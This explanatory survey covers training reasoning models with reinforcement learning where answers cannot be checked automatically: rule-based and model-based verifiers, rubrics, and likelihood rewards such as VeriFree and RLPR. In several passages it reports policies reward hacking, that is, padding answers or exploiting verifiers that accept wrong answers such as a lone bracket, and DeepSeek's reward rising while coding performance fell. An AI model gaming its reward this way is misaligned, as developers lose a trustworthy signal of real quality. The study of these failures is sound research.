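# Reinforcement learning for reasoning where answers cannot be checked automatically

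## How reasoning models are trained with automatic checks, and what changes without them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers use it to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with the first successful use of this training, which the rest of the industry soon adopted.

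Most of that training used mathematics and code, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong almost at once. But people often ask language models for things that no program can mark this way, such as legal advice, short stories or plans for experiments. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to mark answers in medicine, law, science, writing and general conversation, and they disagree about how well these substitutes work.

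### The training loop

The "policy" is the language model in training. It begins as a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, for example a competition problem in mathematics.
2. The policy writes several responses to it. Each response contains a chain of thought (the reasoning text) followed by an answer.
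3. A grader gives each response a number, the reward.
4. The training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with high rewards become more probable and responses with low rewards less probable.

The next round uses the adjusted policy.

Where automatic marking is possible, the grader in step 3 is a rule-based verifier, a program that marks an answer by exact matching, calculation or running tests. It often relies on a reference answer, an answer in the training data that the developers take to be correct. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy puts its final answer in a box, a short script extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the policy's program on a set of test cases. Neither verifier checks the chain of thought, so an answer of 77 earns the full reward even if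 the reasoning behind it is muddled.

This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its reinforcement learning used roughly 30,000 prompts and gave 10 points for a verified answer and nothing otherwise. Lambert traces the idea to earlier work, from 2022 and 2023, that rewarded chains of thought for reaching a known answer.

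*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a larger-scale use of this loop, in which DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without first showing it worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between designated tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, for a total of about 5.3 million graded responses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although the reward had no term for length or word choice.

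### How rewards become an update

DeepSeek's training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The quantity that decides the direction and strength of the push is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

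More generally, if a share *p* of the group is correct, each correct answer gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each wrong answer gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A correct answer therefore counts for more when correct answers are rare. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets +2.65, but if seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version of GRPO for right-or-wrong rewards in which every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response has the same advantage. The update raises or lowers the probability of all these tokens together, including any faulty steps in a response that reached the right answer. GRPO limits the change by clipping the benefit from moving a probability too far in one update, and by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed copy of itself or of an earlier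 model. DeepSeek set this penalty very low and replaced the copy every 400 steps, which allowed R1-Zero to move far from its starting point.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the method succeeds only where the starting model already gives the wanted responses enough probability.

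Dividing by the standard deviation matters more when a grader gives marks on a scale. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.72, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four were wrong and four right. A small error in the grader's marks can change the policy as much as a real difference in correctness. According to Lambert, some developers normalize over a whole batch of prompts instead. This reduces the effect when scores on other prompts are further apart.

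### Why a fixed rule allowed longer training runs

Before RLVR, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. In Lambert's description, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a preference reward model, which gives any new answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score higher. The method suits prompts such as "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics", where clarity, completeness and helpfulness all matter and no single answer is correct.

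In RLHF, the policy trains on a proxy reward, a score meant to measure the quality of its answers. Reward hacking means raising that score without improving the intended quality, or while lowering it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' habits. If annotators slightly favored longer answers, padding earns a higher score, and every update makes padding more common. The policy also drifts towards kinds of text that were absent from the original comparisons, where the reward model has little data to base its scores on.

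*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that in the 2022 paper's experiments, quality rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point.

DeepSeek ran into this problem while training R1. It built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, using another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to choose the better answer in each pair. As precautions, the developers had each pair judged four times, shuffled the order of the answers, and kept the preferred and rejected answers to similar lengths. The reward still rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. This is a single result from one company. Because the helpfulness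 score was not meant to measure contest programming, the result is better evidence that the policy's reasoning got worse than that its answers to everyday questions did. In response, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last reinforcement learning stage.

A rule-based verifier removes much of this risk. In the prime number example, a wrong total earns nothing, however long, confident or well formatted the response is. A rising reward then usually means more correct answers, so developers can keep training. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* gives this as the reason RLVR runs could use more data and more iterations. Lambert adds that many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Tulu 3* tested adding a reward model's scores to the verified rewards. This made the results noisier, and training on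 the verified rewards alone worked better on school mathematics problems.

Rule-based checks also have weaknesses. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, average results across a broad set of tests usually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A verifier can also accept wrong answers, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that developers generally can't detect the verifier's errors from what they observe during training, so they need separate audits of correctness.

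A verifier also checks only part of what makes a response good. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and performed poorly at writing and open-domain questions. A statistical paper with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that verifiable rewards complement human feedback rather than replace it.

### Three ways a checker can be missing

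Researchers often use "non-verifiable" for every task outside mathematics and code. The term covers three different situations, each of which needs a different kind of substitute for automatic checks.

A known answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the question is "A 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for an hour. His electrocardiogram shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF. What is the diagnosis?" and the reference answer is "inferior myocardial infarction". "Inferior STEMI" and "a heart attack affecting the lower wall of the heart" are also right, but exact matching scores both as zero. A looser rule that accepts any mention of "infarction" would pass "anterior myocardial infarction", which names the wrong part of the heart.

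Such mistakes can also push the policy away from right answers. Suppose two of eight answers are right and the program marks only one as right. That answer gets +2.65, while the other right answer gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. The usual remedy is a model-based verifier, a language model that decides whether an answer agrees with the reference answer. DeepSeek used one to select worked examples for R1. It gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and asked whether the new answer was correct.

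Some questions have many good answers, which can be good in different ways. Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit and says the flat needed repainting. A good reply should get the law right for where the tenant lives, mention any deadline, say what evidence to gather, ask for missing facts and be readable without legal training. If one reply is accurate but hard to follow and another is clear but leaves out the deadline, someone has to decide how much each fault matters. A reference answer helps even less with a short story, since two excellent stories on the same theme may not share a sentence.

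When answers cannot be checked automatically, developers use a judge, meaning any language model that grades answers, with or without a reference answer. Judges have known biases. According to Wolfe, they tend to favor longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. To make the grading more exact, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. Gunjal and colleagues show that RLVR is a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check.

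Some answers can only be checked by running an experiment or waiting. Suppose a neurologist asks a model for a plan to find out whether a particular gut bacterium contributes to Parkinson's disease. A judge model can check whether the plan has a control group and a sensible sample size, but neither it nor a panel of neurologists can tell whether the plan will produce a usable result. Carrying out the study would check the plan, but it may take years and cost a great deal. Training at the scale of R1-Zero would require the results of 512 studies for every update to the policy.

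Much shorter delays can also limit training. DeepSeek reported that it made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because the tests took too long to run. It also suggested that future systems might check their results in the real world with chemical or biological reagents. Until such checks are fast and cheap, a reward for a research plan measures how good the plan looks before it is carried out.

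Researchers have proposed several replacements for the automatic checker. Some have a language model compare each answer with a reference answer. Others use a likelihood reward, the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after its own reasoning. Where no reference answer is adequate, proposals include rubrics and judges trained to reason before they score. Some developers mix several kinds of reward in one training stage. Another proposal is to train only on checkable tasks, which may be enough because the skill carries over. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the substitutes as weaker supervision than formal verification, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics make training depend heavily on the quality of the verifier. Researchers still disagree about whether a model judge stays reliable when another model trains against it, whether experts in the field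 find higher-scoring answers better, and whether skill learned on checkable tasks transfers to other tasks.

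## Comparing answers with a reference: model-based verifiers

The smallest change to RLVR is to keep the reference answer and replace the matching program with a model-based verifier. Many reference answers already exist, because experts write them for school, university and professional examinations in fields such as medicine, law, economics and history. Comparing two answers can also take less knowledge than producing one. A model that cannot read an electrocardiogram may still correctly classify "inferior STEMI" and "inferior myocardial infarction" as the same condition. If this holds widely, a small, cheap model can grade answers in fields where it would answer poorly itself, while the reward still depends on an expert's reference answer.

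### Examination questions in 48 subjects

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on two collections of Chinese examination questions, which the team translated into English. One has 773,000 school mathematics questions. The other, ExamQA, has 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and psychology. ExamQA was multiple-choice, so the team deleted the wrong options and had the policy write the answer itself.

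Exact matching often fails on this material. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions have a single numerical answer that a rule can check. The mathematics reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, because many show the working or cover several sub-questions. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the average is one word.

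The team built its verifier in three steps:

1. A policy with 7 billion parameters trained on 40,000 of the questions and wrote four answers to each.
2. A model about ten times larger, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked each answer as matching the reference or not.
3. The team used these 160,000 judgments to fine-tune another 7-billion-parameter (7B) model as the verifier.

The answers came from a policy in training, so they varied in quality and formatting, much like the answers the verifier would later mark. The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response. It replies yes or no without writing out its reasoning, and is instructed to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

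Su and colleagues argue that marking a response is easier with a reference, because the judge only has to compare conclusions rather than look for the first mistake. As evidence, they had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct mark the same responses and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 on the multi-subject questions.

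This test always included the reference, so it does not show how much harder marking is without one. Two models can also agree on a wrong mark. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with two human annotators, who marked 1,000 responses against reference answers. GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.93 overall and 0.91 on general science questions.

### Binary and soft rewards

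The verifier's reply can become either a binary reward, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or a soft reward, which is the probability that the verifier assigns to yes. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already used this probability to score solutions, but without a reference answer.

Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for one answer and 0.99 for another. The soft rewards are these probabilities. If the verifier always outputs the more likely reply, the binary reward is 1 for both answers. If it samples its reply from these probabilities, the binary rewards average 0.60 and 0.99 over many samples, so the soft reward has the same average with less noise.

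The table gives the percent accuracy of a 7B policy on the ExamQA test questions. The reinforcement learning runs used 30,000 training questions and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO.

| Training | STEM | Social sciences | Humanities | Applied sciences | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers | 24.6 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
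| Rule, binary reward | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B verifier, binary reward | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| 7B verifier, soft reward | 32.7 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 28.6 | 27.4 | 31.2 |

With soft rewards, the verifier beat the rule by 6 to 8 points in every group of subjects. It also did slightly better than the 72B model that had supplied its training judgments; that model reached 30.3%. The advantage of soft over binary rewards was less consistent. It shrank to 2 points with a second algorithm, vanished with a third, and was almost absent in mathematics.

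More data widened the gap between the verifier and the rule. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, multi-subject accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier's binary reward but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

The experiment probably makes the verifier look better than it is, for two reasons. The rule was crude, since it only checked whether the reference text appeared in the response. Also, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both provided the judgments used to train the verifier and graded the final test, so wrong answers that both models accept would count as correct. The close agreement with GPT-4o makes it unlikely that these shared mistakes explain the whole gain.

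### Partial credit for questions with several parts

A soft reward reflects the verifier's confidence that the whole answer matches the reference, and isn't meant to measure how much of the answer is right. If a policy solves three parts of a four-part chemistry problem, a verifier that is confident the whole answer doesn't match will still give a reward close to zero.

*StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, describes a verifier that marks each sub-question separately. ByteDance built it for examination problems that combine text with images, and found that 37.12% of such questions were hard or impossible to check with simple rules. The verifier compares each part of the answer with the reference and gives it 1 if the two are equivalent in meaning or mathematically, and 0 otherwise. If a sub-question has several blanks, their marks are averaged first. The reward is then

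reward = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ) ÷ *k*

where *k* is the number of sub-questions and *m*ⱼ is the average mark on sub-question *j*. Suppose a problem has two sub-questions. The policy gets the first right and fills in one of the two blanks in the second. Its reward is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, while all-or-nothing marking would give 0.

Partial credit also helps when no answer in a group is completely right. All-or-nothing marking would give every answer 0, so a GRPO policy would learn nothing from the group. Partial credit gives an answer with one mistake a higher score than an answer with three.

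ByteDance trained the verifier on more than 200,000 marked examples. The verifier agreed with human experts on 96.83% of a separate test set, and the policy trained with it achieved the best published results on six of twelve public benchmarks. That policy had already been trained on more than 50,000 worked solutions, so the results do not show how much partial credit helped.

### Questions from the web

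For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected questions and reference answers from the web. They started with about 5 million items from sites such as StackExchange and educational portals, then returned to the original pages and kept the questions with human-written answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro selected about 1 million with short, checkable answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each of these eight times. The team removed questions the model always got right, which were too easy, and those it always got wrong, which were often faulty. About 230,000 remained, in subjects including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities.

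The team trained its verifier, which has only 1.5 billion parameters, on Gemini's answers and marks. Unlike Su and colleagues' verifier, it writes out its reasoning before it replies true or false. In one example, a question about the work needed to push a box has the reference answer "4.9 J", and the policy writes "4.9 N·m". The two are equal because a joule is a newton-metre, but the rule rejected the policy's answer, while the verifier accepted it. Among 50,000 answers that Gemini had marked correct, the rule accepted 22.2% and the verifier 78.7%. This comparison includes only answers marked correct, so it does not show how often either accepts a wrong answer.

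Training raised a 7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 47.7% to 58.9%. Its mathematics score rose from 58.9% to 75.5%, its philosophy score from 34.9% to 44.3% and its law score from 25.5% to 32.1%.

The verifier accounts for a small part of such gains. In a separate 120-step experiment, a 4B model that started at 51.6% reached 58.1% with the rule and 60.1% with the verifier. The rule thus produced 6.5 of the 8.5 points gained with the verifier, even though it missed most of the right answers. One reason may be that such a rule wastes correct attempts but rarely rewards wrong ones. But the score with the rule levelled off after about 60 steps, while the score with the verifier was still rising at the end.

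### How accurate the comparisons are

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. Huang and colleagues measured both on answers from a strong reasoning model. Three common rule-based verifiers had a precision of at least 0.98. Their recall was 0.78 to 0.95 on mathematics datasets, but only 0.35 to 0.58 on the General-Reasoner questions. On mathematics, recall also fell as the models writing the answers became stronger. General-Reasoner's 1.5B verifier did better on the same mathematics datasets, with a precision of at least 0.98 and a recall of at least 0.95.

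A verifier can have high precision and still accept a substantial share of wrong answers. Suppose a strong model writes 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a verifier accepts 870 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The verifier's precision is 870 ÷ 888, or about 0.98, although it accepted 18% of the wrong answers. This error rate matters more early in training, when most answers may be wrong.

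Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right answers, while model-based verifiers mostly err by accepting wrong ones. In one of these studies, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If such errors fall at random, they multiply the training signal by

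1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

This gives about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model, so the rule was the better marker for these problems.

A hybrid verifier therefore applies the rule first and uses a model to recheck only the answers the rule rejects. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a hybrid raised the average mathematics score from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. The benefit was larger on the General-Reasoner questions. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 36.4% before training, 41.4% with the rule and 45.0% with a hybrid. A more accurate verifier does not always help this much. Gupta and Joshi cite one, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a standard rule but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

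Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied answers that are harder to compare, such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They collected 168 answers on which a rule-based verifier and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people decide which of the two was right. They also trained a 4B policy with three verifiers. Before training, the policy's average score across several mathematics and science benchmarks was 13.3.

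| Verifier | Agreement with people on disputed answers | Score after training on mostly numerical answers | Score after training on complex expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Reasoner's 1.5B verifier | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The rule's 6% accuracy is a result of how the team chose the cases and is not typical. When the answers were mostly numbers, the choice of verifier changed the final score by less than 2 points. When they were complex expressions, only the strongest verifier produced a large gain, and the 1.5B verifier left the policy worse than before. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from another study, in which judges that were 81% accurate or less made a policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

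Random errors at this rate should slow learning without reversing it. The 1.5B verifier probably accepted certain kinds of wrong answer repeatedly. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers accept a lone bracket as an answer. The result also limits the claim that comparing answers is easy, because deciding whether two long expressions are equal is itself a mathematics problem that a small model may not be able to solve.

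### What an answer key leaves out

Aggarwal and colleagues had no human reference answers for their new questions, so they had GPT-OSS-120B answer each one eight times and kept an answer if at least five attempts agreed. Reference answers made this way include any mistake that the model makes consistently. The same model was also the strongest verifier in their comparison, and having written the reference answers may have helped it.

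Reference answers from the web also contain errors. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, started with 232,000 General-Reasoner questions and kept only 3,600. They removed many that were too easy or that a strong model never solved. They also removed questions on which a weak model was marked correct more often than a strong one, since the reference answer was often wrong in these cases. They filtered science questions more strictly than other subjects because both the reference answers and the verifier were less reliable there.

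The need for a clear match also limits which questions can be used. Ma and colleagues kept only questions with short answers, and their reward subtracts up to half a point when a correct answer differs in length from the reference. Su and colleagues' verifier, like rule-based checks, ignores the reasoning, so a policy asked whether a contract is valid can earn the full reward with a bad argument or a guess. Restricting the answer format further can make training less effective. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote questions on the same topics in different formats, and the policy's average score was 31.8 after training on complex expressions, 31.2 on numbers and 25.2 on multiple choice.

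A correct answer that differs from the reference answer gets no reward. Suppose an economics question asks why a higher minimum wage might not reduce employment, and the reference answer is "employers have the power to set wages below the competitive level". If the model answers that higher pay reduces staff turnover, it has also given a recognized reason, but a verifier that follows its instructions will reject it. A more accurate verifier would do the same, because the problem is treating one good answer as the only one. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes the verifier and rewards the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer, but this reward still depends on which answer someone chose to write down.

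## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A model-based verifier takes up memory throughout training, has to mark every response, and makes mistakes that reward hacking can exploit. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, needs only the policy and the reference answer. It has three steps:

1. The policy writes its reasoning for a question.
2. The training program adds the reference answer after the reasoning, in place of the policy's own answer.
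3. The policy calculates the probability of the reference answer at that point, and this probability is the reward.

In the earlier question about the man with chest pain, the policy should give "inferior myocardial infarction" a high probability if the reasoning includes the fact that leads II, III and aVF view the lower wall of the heart, and a low probability if the reasoning places the damage at the front of the heart. The calculation takes little extra compute because a language model can score a given text in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

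### How VeriFree follows from right-or-wrong rewards

Let *x* be the question, *z* the reasoning, *y* the policy's own answer and *a* the reference answer. π(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y* after that question and reasoning. An exact-match rule gives a reward of 1 if *y* = *a* and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is

Σ π(*y* | *x*, *z*) × 1[*y* = *a*] = π(*a* | *x*, *z*)

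The sum covers every possible answer. The term 1[*y* = *a*] equals 1 for the reference answer and 0 for all others, so only the probability of the reference answer remains. Averaging over the reasoning that the policy might write gives the VeriFree objective:

*J* = E[π(*a* | *x*, *z*)]

This is the same objective as RLVR with exact matching, but VeriFree estimates it with less noise, much as a verifier's soft reward is less noisy than a sampled yes or no. If a piece of reasoning gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3, the exact-match reward for a sampled answer has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.3. The policy still samples its reasoning, so some randomness remains, but the paper proves that the variance of the update is never higher than with exact matching.

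The update itself has two parts:

∇*J* = E[π(*a* | *x*, *z*) × (∇log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇log π(*a* | *x*, *z*))]

∇ stands for the change in the policy's parameters that most increases the quantity after it. The reasoning term, ∇log π(*z* | *x*), makes the sampled reasoning more probable. The answer term, ∇log π(*a* | *x*, *z*), is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer. The reward multiplies both terms, so reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable has more influence on the update. VeriFree also reduces the weight on the reasoning term by the average reward of the other responses to the same question. Without this subtraction, a 1.7B model's final accuracy was more than 3 points lower.

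The derivation only works if exactly one string is correct. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5", and good reasoning leads the policy to give "8/5" a probability of 0.50 and "1.6" a probability of 0.45. A verifier that accepts both would give an average reward of 0.95, while VeriFree gives 0.50. The answer term also trains the policy to prefer "8/5", although "1.6" is also correct.

The VeriFree paper tested how much this matters by adding other correct forms of the reference answers to a mathematics dataset. Scores improved only slightly. But a short mathematical answer has far fewer equivalent forms than a sentence explaining a diagnosis or a legal rule.

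### What happens when answers get longer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.33. A 200-token answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to produce a useful update. VeriFree uses only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens for training.

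Other methods use different formulas. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean of the token probabilities. Some developers use the log-probability, which turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, sometimes divided by the answer's length. NOVER (2025) uses the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities, where a token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. JEPO (Tang and colleagues, 2025) scores a group of responses together by taking the log of the answer's average probability across them.

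| Reward | Formula for an answer with token probabilities p₁ to pₙ | 5 tokens at 0.8 | 200 tokens at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.33 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| RLPR | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −1.1 | −44.6 |
| Average log-probability | log-probability ÷ n | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| NOVER (lower is better) | geometric mean of 1/p₁, 1/p₂, …, 1/pₙ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
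| JEPO | log of the group's mean answer probability | −1.1 | −44.6 |

The JEPO figures assume that every response in the group gives the answer the same probability. JEPO differs from the log-probability when some responses give the answer a much higher probability than others. If four attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average of their logs is −1.78, but JEPO's figure, the log of their average, is −1.29. This is a closer estimate of how likely the policy is to reach the answer, because the one good attempt contributes a lot to the average.

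The choice of formula also affects how much a small improvement counts. If better reasoning raises every token in a 200-token answer from 0.80 to 0.82, the product becomes about 140 times larger and the log-probability rises by 4.9, but the mean rises by only 0.02. The mean is therefore steadier, and a synonym that the policy finds unlikely lowers it only slightly, but it can also understate a serious error. In a ten-token answer where nine tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the word "not" has 0.01, the mean is still 0.81.

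Log-based rewards also weight the answer term differently. VeriFree multiplies it by the probability of the reference answer, while JEPO's single-response form and LaTRO, a related method from 2024, always give it a weight of 1. (LaTRO also subtracts a penalty for reasoning that drifts from a fixed copy of the model.) The VeriFree paper gives the example of reasoning that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the reference answer is 6. A weight of 1 still trains the policy to write "6" after this reasoning, which the paper hypothesizes may teach it that answers need not follow from their reasoning. An advantage of the fixed weight is that the policy can still learn from questions where the reference answer is very unlikely at first.

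### Results on short answers

VeriFree trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 of General-Reasoner's web questions. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B model improved from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with General-Reasoner's 1.5B verifier instead raised it to 65.9%. For the 1.7B and 4B models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, VeriFree scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher. These margins are small, so VeriFree's clearest benefit is achieving about the same accuracy without a second model.

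Yu and colleagues used 77,000 non-mathematical prompts from the same source and added two steps to the mean-probability method. First, they subtracted the mean probability that the reference answer has without reasoning. Reasoning that raises this probability from 0.60 to 0.75 earns 0.15, and reasoning that lowers it earns 0. Second, they dropped prompts on which all responses earned similar rewards. Removing either step lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, by 2.7 to 2.9 points.

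The table gives average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

General-Reasoner, which also started from Qwen2.5 7B, scored 52.0. RLPR's result depended on using the mean. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with the product, the Qwen model's TheoremQA score fell from 55.4 to 33.5, lower than before training.

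They also checked the reward against human marks on 50 mathematics questions and 50 general ones, with eight responses to each. They measured how reliably each method ranks right responses above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the general questions, a rule scored 0.61 and General-Reasoner's verifier scored 0.69. The mean probability beat the verifier on both sets, even when a model with only 0.5 billion parameters calculated it. But this measure favors graded scores, because a verifier that outputs only true or false cannot rank two responses it marks the same.

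It is unclear whether RLPR or VeriFree is better. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree on Qwen2.5 7B and got an average of 49.4, below even the rule. But in *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used seven tests of logic, coding and writing to compare models trained from the same starting point, and VeriFree scored 43.6 to RLPR's 37.0. We can't infer much about long answers from either result, because General-Reasoner's developers selected questions with short ones.

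### A direct comparison, including long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) tests most of these rewards under the same conditions. The team trained two 3B models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) contain mathematics problems with short answers. NuminaProof has about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and Alpaca has about 50,000 general instructions, mostly with long replies. The team also trained models by supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, without any reasoning, and with exact-match rewards on the short-answer problems.

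On short answers, all the rewards led to similar accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. For Qwen on MATH, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 55.9% with exact matching, 56.5% with the product, 57.4% with the mean and 56.8% with the log-probability. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 18.3%, so learning to reason helped.

The log-probability did worse when the model sampled its answers at random according to their probabilities, with Qwen scoring 44.2% on MATH, compared with 55.4% for exact matching. The log-probability rewards the policy for avoiding very low probabilities. Raising the reference answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The policy therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes selects a wrong one.

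The same behavior also lowers perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. On MATH, Qwen's perplexity was 1.55 with the log-probability as the reward, 5.85 with the product and 8.25 with exact matching.

The table shows Qwen's results on long answers. Reasoning length is in tokens and includes about five tokens of formatting.

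| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Product (VeriFree) | 3.27 | 225 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Mean (similar to RLPR) | 2.78 | 10 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 17 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.77 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

With the product of token probabilities as the reward, the policy learned nothing from the proofs, as expected for long answers. With the log-probability as the reward, it matched supervised fine-tuning but almost stopped reasoning. Without reasoning, only the answer term of the objective remains, and that term is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. The Llama model showed the same pattern.

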